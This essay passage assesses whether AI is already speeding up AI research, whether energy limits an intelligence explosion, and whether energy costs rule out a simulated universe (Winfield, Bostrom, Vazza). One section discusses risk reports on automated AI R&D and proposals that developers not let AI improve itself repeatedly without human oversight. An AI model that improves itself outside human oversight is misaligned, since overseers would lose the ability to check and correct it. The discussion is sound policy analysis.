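Extra computing may also explain part of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computing for their experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. With computing held fixed, AI would have to multiply the researchers' output by about 3.5 to double the rate of progress. When Tadepalli allows for extra computing, he attributes less than half of the acceleration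 to AI.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong. The blogger observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up with the same technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's researchers partly agree. They think other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, but they credit AI with most of the later acceleration.

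Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models predict unseen code. The models' average error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress in that period came from later stages of training.

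This evidence undermines Winfield's view that self-improvement starts only after an AI matches a person and understands itself completely. AI is already helping to build better AI, though people still choose most of the goals. The evidence does not establish that an intelligence explosion has begun. How far self-improvement will go depends on the size of the effect, which is still very uncertain given METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9.

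### Energy as a brake

In 2015, Krauss estimated that a machine mind would need more than 10 terawatts, over half of what humanity was using at the time. A brain needs about 10 watts. Closing this trillionfold gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or about 120 years at one doubling every three years.

Sandberg replied that efficiency was doubling every 1.57 years, which would cut the wait to about 63 years. He also argued that a designed AI need not work like a brain. For example, a person takes about an hour to sort a thousand items, while a computer takes microseconds because it doesn't need billions of neurons to represent the task. Even for a copy of a brain, Sandberg says, the energy estimate can be almost anything, depending on how many operations per second one assumes. He cites a median estimate of 10^18, but had used figures as high as 10^25 to be safe. At the efficiency of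 the Grok 4 training run, the lower figure would require about 2 megawatts and the higher one 22 terawatts.

AI has since become far more capable while using far less than Krauss's 10 terawatts. Ostrovsky's estimate for all the world's AI computing in mid-2026 is tens of gigawatts, at most a hundredth of what Krauss expected a single machine mind to use.

Energy could still slow an intelligence explosion, because AI research needs experiments, and the computers that run them need electricity. Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run short of resources such as energy, but he expects foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of improving AI. He seems to be right on present figures, since AI's power use would have to double at least seven times to reach the 17 terawatts that humanity used in 2010. The more immediate limit is how fast companies can build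 power stations, grids and chip factories. Anthropic lists this among the things that could stall progress, though it thinks a stall unlikely. A shortage of electricity would slow research but not necessarily stop it. Tadepalli's model implies that even with no new computing, ten times as much research labour would speed up software progress about 3.5 times.

### Caution and ethical approval

Winfield considers the risk improbable but still recommends being "cautious and prepared", and suggests that robotics and AI research should require ethical approval, as research on human subjects does. He objects to obsessive worry, which he thinks gives one hypothesis more attention than the evidence justifies and distracts people from climate change, inequality and bioterrorism.

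AI companies now treat self-improvement as a practical matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed its early-warning threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on capability and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan writes that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself repeatedly without human oversight. Pachocki's plan is less strict than Winfield's, because it relies on each company to hold itself back, whereas an ethics committee can refuse permission for an experiment.

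## Whether energy rules out our living in a simulation

In the last part of the essay, Winfield turns from simulating a mind to simulating the universe. He is sure that the universe is real, and he wants to answer Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from a forecast that a civilisation with mature technology could run many convincing simulations of its own history. Suppose one civilisation runs a thousand, each with as many people as the original. Out of every 1,001 people with lives like ours, 1,000 would then live in a simulation. None of them could tell from the inside whether they were simulated, so each should conclude that they probably are.

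This conclusion does not follow if almost no civilisation survives long enough, or if almost none of the survivors runs many simulations of this kind. Bostrom claims only that one of these is true or we almost certainly live in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* he gives our living in a simulation a "substantial probability" but no number.

An energy argument fits into Bostrom's scheme more easily than Winfield suggests. If such simulations need more energy than any civilisation can find, nobody runs them. We would then know which of Bostrom's three possibilities is true, but we would not have refuted him.

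### Parsimony and the reality gap

Winfield first appeals to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. He calls a simulated universe a "fantastically complicated explanation" for what we experience, about as implausible as an omnipotent creator. This objection is fair against anyone who offers a simulation to explain why the universe exists. But Bostrom assumes that the world is as we believe it to be, then asks what follows if civilisations like ours go on to build simulations. Anyone who expects them to do so already believes in a world with many simulations and few originals, so Occam's razor is little help in working out which of them we live in.

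He then draws on his experience as a roboticist. Robots that work perfectly in a simulator often fail when engineers build them, especially if artificial evolution produced the design, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. A better simulator narrows the gap, but Winfield has found that each extra 1% of fidelity takes far more than 1% extra resources, and he suspects that perfect fidelity would take infinite resources. He compares this to hi-fi, where perfectly reproducing the sound of a Stradivarius would cost more than hiring the violin and someone to play it.

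Engineers discover the gap by comparing the simulated robot with a real one, but a person who had spent their whole life in a simulation would have no real world to compare it with. The gap is also becoming easier to overcome. In November 2026, Robohub reported a training method that lets robot swarms reliably transfer behaviours learned in simulation to real robots.

Winfield expects the reply that a simulation need only be good enough. He answers that we find more detail whenever we look deeper into the universe, that the Voyager 1 spacecraft left the Solar System without hitting an artificial boundary, and that we see no glitches. But a simulator would only need to produce the radio signal that Voyager sends back. Bostrom suggests that advanced simulators could also edit the memories of anyone who saw a glitch, or restart from a saved point. The absence of glitches is therefore almost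 no evidence against the hypothesis, but the hypothesis is also very hard to test directly. Bostrom does accept indirect evidence. For example, if we learned that almost every advanced civilisation destroys itself, we should think it less likely that we live in a simulation.

### The worm and the Go champion

Winfield's main objection is his conjecture that any non-trivial simulation of a complex system x uses more energy than x does, which he writes as e(sim(x)) > e(x). He says how much more depends on the simulation's fidelity. He supports the conjecture with two comparisons but does not derive it.

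Winfield says that simulating the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* takes about 9 J an hour, some 2,000 times the 0.004 J an hour that the living worm uses. Neither figure is right. He got 9 J by dividing the 90 J that each fitness test of his robot controller used by the ten hours that the whole evolutionary run took, although a single test took about a third of a second. The energy per simulated hour depends on how much simulated time a test covered. If it covered one minute, the simulation used 5,400 J per simulated hour. Winfield's 9 J an hour would be correct only if every test covered ten hours.

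In the 2014 paper, Winfield gave the 0.004 J figure for a "very small (1mg) organism", not for *C. elegans*, which is several hundred times lighter as an adult. Hur, Mittapally and colleagues (2020), in *Sub-nanowatt resolution direct calorimetry for probing real-time metabolic activity*, measured the heat given off by single worms. An adult produced about 92 nanowatts, or 0.00033 J an hour. At their average heat output of 56 microwatts per milligram, such a worm weighs less than two micrograms.

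Both corrections strengthen Winfield's argument. Using the measured figure for the worm raises the ratio from 2,000 to 27,000, and also assuming one-minute tests raises it to 16 million. The ratio still does not compare a worm with its simulation, because the robot's controller had only about 100 artificial neurons, each much simpler than a worm's.

Winfield's other comparison is with AlphaGo. He says that Lee Sedol burned about 170 Calories in a two-hour match, an average of roughly 100 W, and that AlphaGo used 50,000 times more, which would be about 5 MW. He gives no source, but the same ratio appears in a blog post by Mattheij, *Another Way Of Looking At Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, which compares an estimated 1 MW for AlphaGo with the 20 W used by Lee's brain. If Winfield took the ratio from there, he applied it to Lee's whole body and so got a figure for AlphaGo five times Mattheij's estimate.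 Mattheij's own inputs, 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips at 200 W each, add up to only 440 kW.

DeepMind's figures are much lower. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) charts the rated power of the chips in each version of AlphaGo. An early version used 176 graphics chips, rated at just over 40 kW in total. The version that beat Lee used 48 of Google's specialised AI chips, rated at about 10 kW in total, which is 100 times the power of Lee's body. The whole system probably drew more, because the chart seems to count only these chips. By October 2017, AlphaGo Zero needed four such chips, which would draw a little under a kilowatt in total if each drew as much power as before. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

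Humans no longer have an energy advantage in chess. Mattheij notes that by 2009 a program on a mobile phone was as strong as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997. A phone uses less power than a brain, but none of these programs simulates its opponent. As Sandberg argues, a machine need not copy a brain to do the same work, so AlphaGo's power use, whether it was 5 MW or 10 kW, is little evidence about the inequality.

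The worm is better evidence, but only about the computers of 2014. At the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10^-21 J per bit, 92 nanowatts is enough to erase 3 × 10^13 bits a second. That is 6 billion a second for each of the worm's 5,000 synapses, which seems far more than a simulation at the level of neurons would need. The laws of physics therefore allow a computer to simulate a worm's nervous system on less energy than the worm uses. Winfield's conjecture becomes more plausible if the simulation must also model every molecule.

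### Scaling up to a person

Winfield returns to his version of Kleiber's law to estimate the energy needed to simulate a person from the energy needed to simulate a worm. In this version, the energy is proportional to C^X(F), where C is measured in synapses and the exponent X depends on the fidelity, F. He doesn't say how to measure F or how X changes with it, so we have to guess X to get an answer.

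A human brain has at least 20 billion times as many synapses as the worm. Multiplying Winfield's 9 J an hour by 20 billion raised to the power X gives the energy needed each hour to simulate one person.

| Exponent X | Power to simulate one person | Multiple of a human body's 100 W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 130 kW | 1,300 |
| 1 | 50 MW | 500,000 |
| 1.2 | 6 GW | 60 million |

Winfield gives reasons for exponents at both ends of this table. He expects the exponent to be above 1 when he discusses evolution, but when he discusses simulated universes, he cites Kleiber's range of 0.66 to 0.75 for animals and suspects that the same law applies to computing.

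Values of X in the lower range would undermine his argument. From worm to human, real energy use rises about a billionfold while the number of synapses rises 20-billionfold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.88. If X is smaller than that, the ratio of simulation energy to real energy falls as creatures become more complex. At 0.75, it falls from 27,000 for the worm to 1,300 for the human, and it could drop below 1 for something more complex still.

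Winfield says that the energy needed to simulate everyone on Earth would be "a very big number indeed", but he does not work it out. With X at 1, simulating eight billion people would take 4 × 10^17 W, which is more than 20,000 times humanity's energy use in 2010 but about a billionth of the Sun's output. With X at 1.2, it would take about a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. Starting from 5,400 J an hour instead of 9 would multiply both fractions by 600, but they would still be below one ten-thousandth. By Winfield's own formula, a civilisation could therefore simulate every human alive with a small fraction of one star's output. To rule out a simulation, he needs the rest of the universe to take far more energy to simulate.

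### From organisms to the universe

Winfield argues that if simulating any complex system takes more energy than the system consumes, then simulating the universe would take more energy than the universe contains. He concludes that our descendants could not run such a simulation, so we are not living in one.

This argument assumes that the inequality holds for every system and not just for organisms, that the simulators copy the whole universe at high fidelity, and that their universe has no more energy than ours. Winfield also switches from the energy a system consumes to the energy it contains, which for most things is vastly greater.

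Storms and stars are counterexamples to a general inequality. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10^26 W, but an astrophysicist can model it on a supercomputer that draws 10 MW, about 10^19 times less. Forecasters simulate hurricanes with a tiny fraction of the energy the storms release.

Winfield could reply that these models are too crude to count against the inequality. A model of the Sun follows large blocks of gas and ignores individual particles, and he did say that the energy needed depends on fidelity. That seems a reasonable defence, but he would then have to show that a crude, low-energy simulation could not contain people like us. He says only that the fidelity must be "sufficient for our conscious experience", and doesn't say how much that is.

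### Vazza's calculation

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza offers a stronger version of the argument, based on physics, in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025). He begins with the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of space can hold. For a sphere of radius R that contains energy E, the maximum is 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. He then multiplies this by the Landauer limit, kT ln 2 per bit, to get a total energy of 2πkTER/(ħc). For T he uses 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the background radiation in space, which keeps the total low.

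Dividing this total by E gives 2πkTR/(ħc), which is greater than 1 for any object with a radius above about 0.14 millimetres. For larger objects, storing the maximum possible information takes more energy than the object contains, including the energy in its mass. This is close to a derivation of Winfield's inequality, but only for perfect fidelity. Vazza applies the method to three cases.

| What the computer simulates | Information (bits) | Energy to store it (J) | Comparison |
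|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, in full detail | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 | 3 × 10^30 times the universe's own energy |
| Earth, in full detail | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.6 × 10^52 | About half the mass-energy of a large star cluster |
| Earth, in reduced detail | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 | The Sun's output for two minutes |

Full detail means detail down to the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres. Simulating Earth in this detail would take roughly the same amount of energy again at every time step. But the bound is only an upper limit on the information Earth holds. Earth has about 10^50 atoms, so 10^75 bits would allow about 10^25 bits per atom.

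The reduced version is a harder test for defenders of the simulation hypothesis. Vazza asks how coarse a simulated Earth could be before our experiments revealed the simulation. Seismologists can see details of about 100 kilometres near the Earth's core, so a simulator might leave out finer detail there. But neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, pass through the planet, and physicists have detected one with an energy of about 10^17 electronvolts. Its wavelength is about 10^-23 metres, which Vazza takes as the coarsest resolution that fits the data.

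An advanced civilisation would have enough energy to store a simulation at this resolution, but running it would be far harder. Light crosses 10^-23 metres in about 4 × 10^-32 seconds, so every bit needs some 10^31 operations per simulated second. Vazza assumes the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a black hole, which performs at most about 6 × 10^17 operations per bit per second. It would need between 1.3 million and 95 million years to simulate one second on Earth. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but his 4.2 × 10^13 seconds is 1.3 million years.) Running the simulation in real time would take more power than all the stars in the visible universe produce.

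The simulation's speed matters less than its power needs, since people inside a slow simulation would not notice the slowness. Vazza also tries a longer time step of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval measured directly. A simulated second then takes between 40 and 10,000 seconds to compute, but the computer still needs between 0.1 and 100 times the power that colliding clusters of galaxies release.

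Vazza accepts that his limits apply only if the simulators' universe works like ours. He generated a million imaginary universes by varying six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, over 40 orders of magnitude. In some of them, a computer could simulate the reduced Earth in real time on a modest power supply, but their constants differ enormously from ours. If the laws themselves are different, he thinks we can't say anything. A conscious character in the video game *Pac-Man* would measure energy in power pellets and could never work out that gravity exists. Winfield does not consider the possibility that the simulators' universe works differently from ours, although a commenter on his 2016 post raised it.

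### Rendering only what people notice

Bostrom's main reply is that nobody needs to simulate a whole planet. In his 2003 paper, he had already called simulating the entire universe at the quantum level "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics. He proposed leaving out the inside of the Earth, storing distant stars in compressed form and filling in microscopic details when somebody looks. In the FAQ, he compares this to video games that create the landscape as the player reaches it. Simulators could also read the simulated brains to predict where people were about to look. He writes that critics such as Vazza "miss the point" by assuming a complete simulation.

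Vazza had considered a version of this. He accepts that a simulator could feed astronomers invented data, and that simulating one person's brain, which hallucinates everything else, poses no obvious problem. But he argues that once many people share a world and do experiments in it, keeping their experiences consistent soon requires a detailed model of the Earth.

Edge and Brown (2026) challenged Vazza in a commentary in *Frontiers in Physics*, which had published his paper. According to *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an article about the commentary, Vazza asserts this escalation without demonstrating it. A simulation would need to give consistent answers only where somebody asks a question. In the neutrino case, it could produce the right flashes of light in the detector without tracking anything through the planet.

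This seems right as a criticism of Vazza's numbers, but nobody in the dispute has calculated how much energy it would take to keep a simulation consistent. The article suggests that simulating experience may take little energy because people process only about 10 bits of information a second. But that figure measures a brain's output, not the work done inside it. A Go board has 361 points, so each of AlphaGo's moves carried less than 9 bits, yet AlphaGo used kilowatts of power to choose them.

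Bostrom admits an exception to filling in details on demand. People build devices, such as computers, that use unobserved microscopic processes to produce results they can check. The simulators would have to do the computers' calculations or find a shortcut to the same answers. At present this would add little to the power needed, because all the world's AI computing uses tens of gigawatts, about a ten-millionth of the 4 × 10^17 W that Winfield's formula gives for simulating eight billion people.

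In April 2026, Vazza (2026) replied on Mastodon that he stood by his paper. He said he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test, and had made clear that these did not include a simulated single mind or a host universe with different laws. He attributed the disagreement to a clash of scholarly cultures. He was less careful in the paper's abstract, where he wrote that "any version" of the hypothesis needs an impossible or astronomical amount of energy or power.

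Winfield's argument does rule out a full-fidelity copy of our universe running inside a universe like ours. Vazza's calculation supports that conclusion without relying on the worm or Go examples, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it. Bostrom thinks that even if some other universe had enough energy for complete copies, we would be unlikely to live in one, because the same computers could run vastly more simulations that need less computation.
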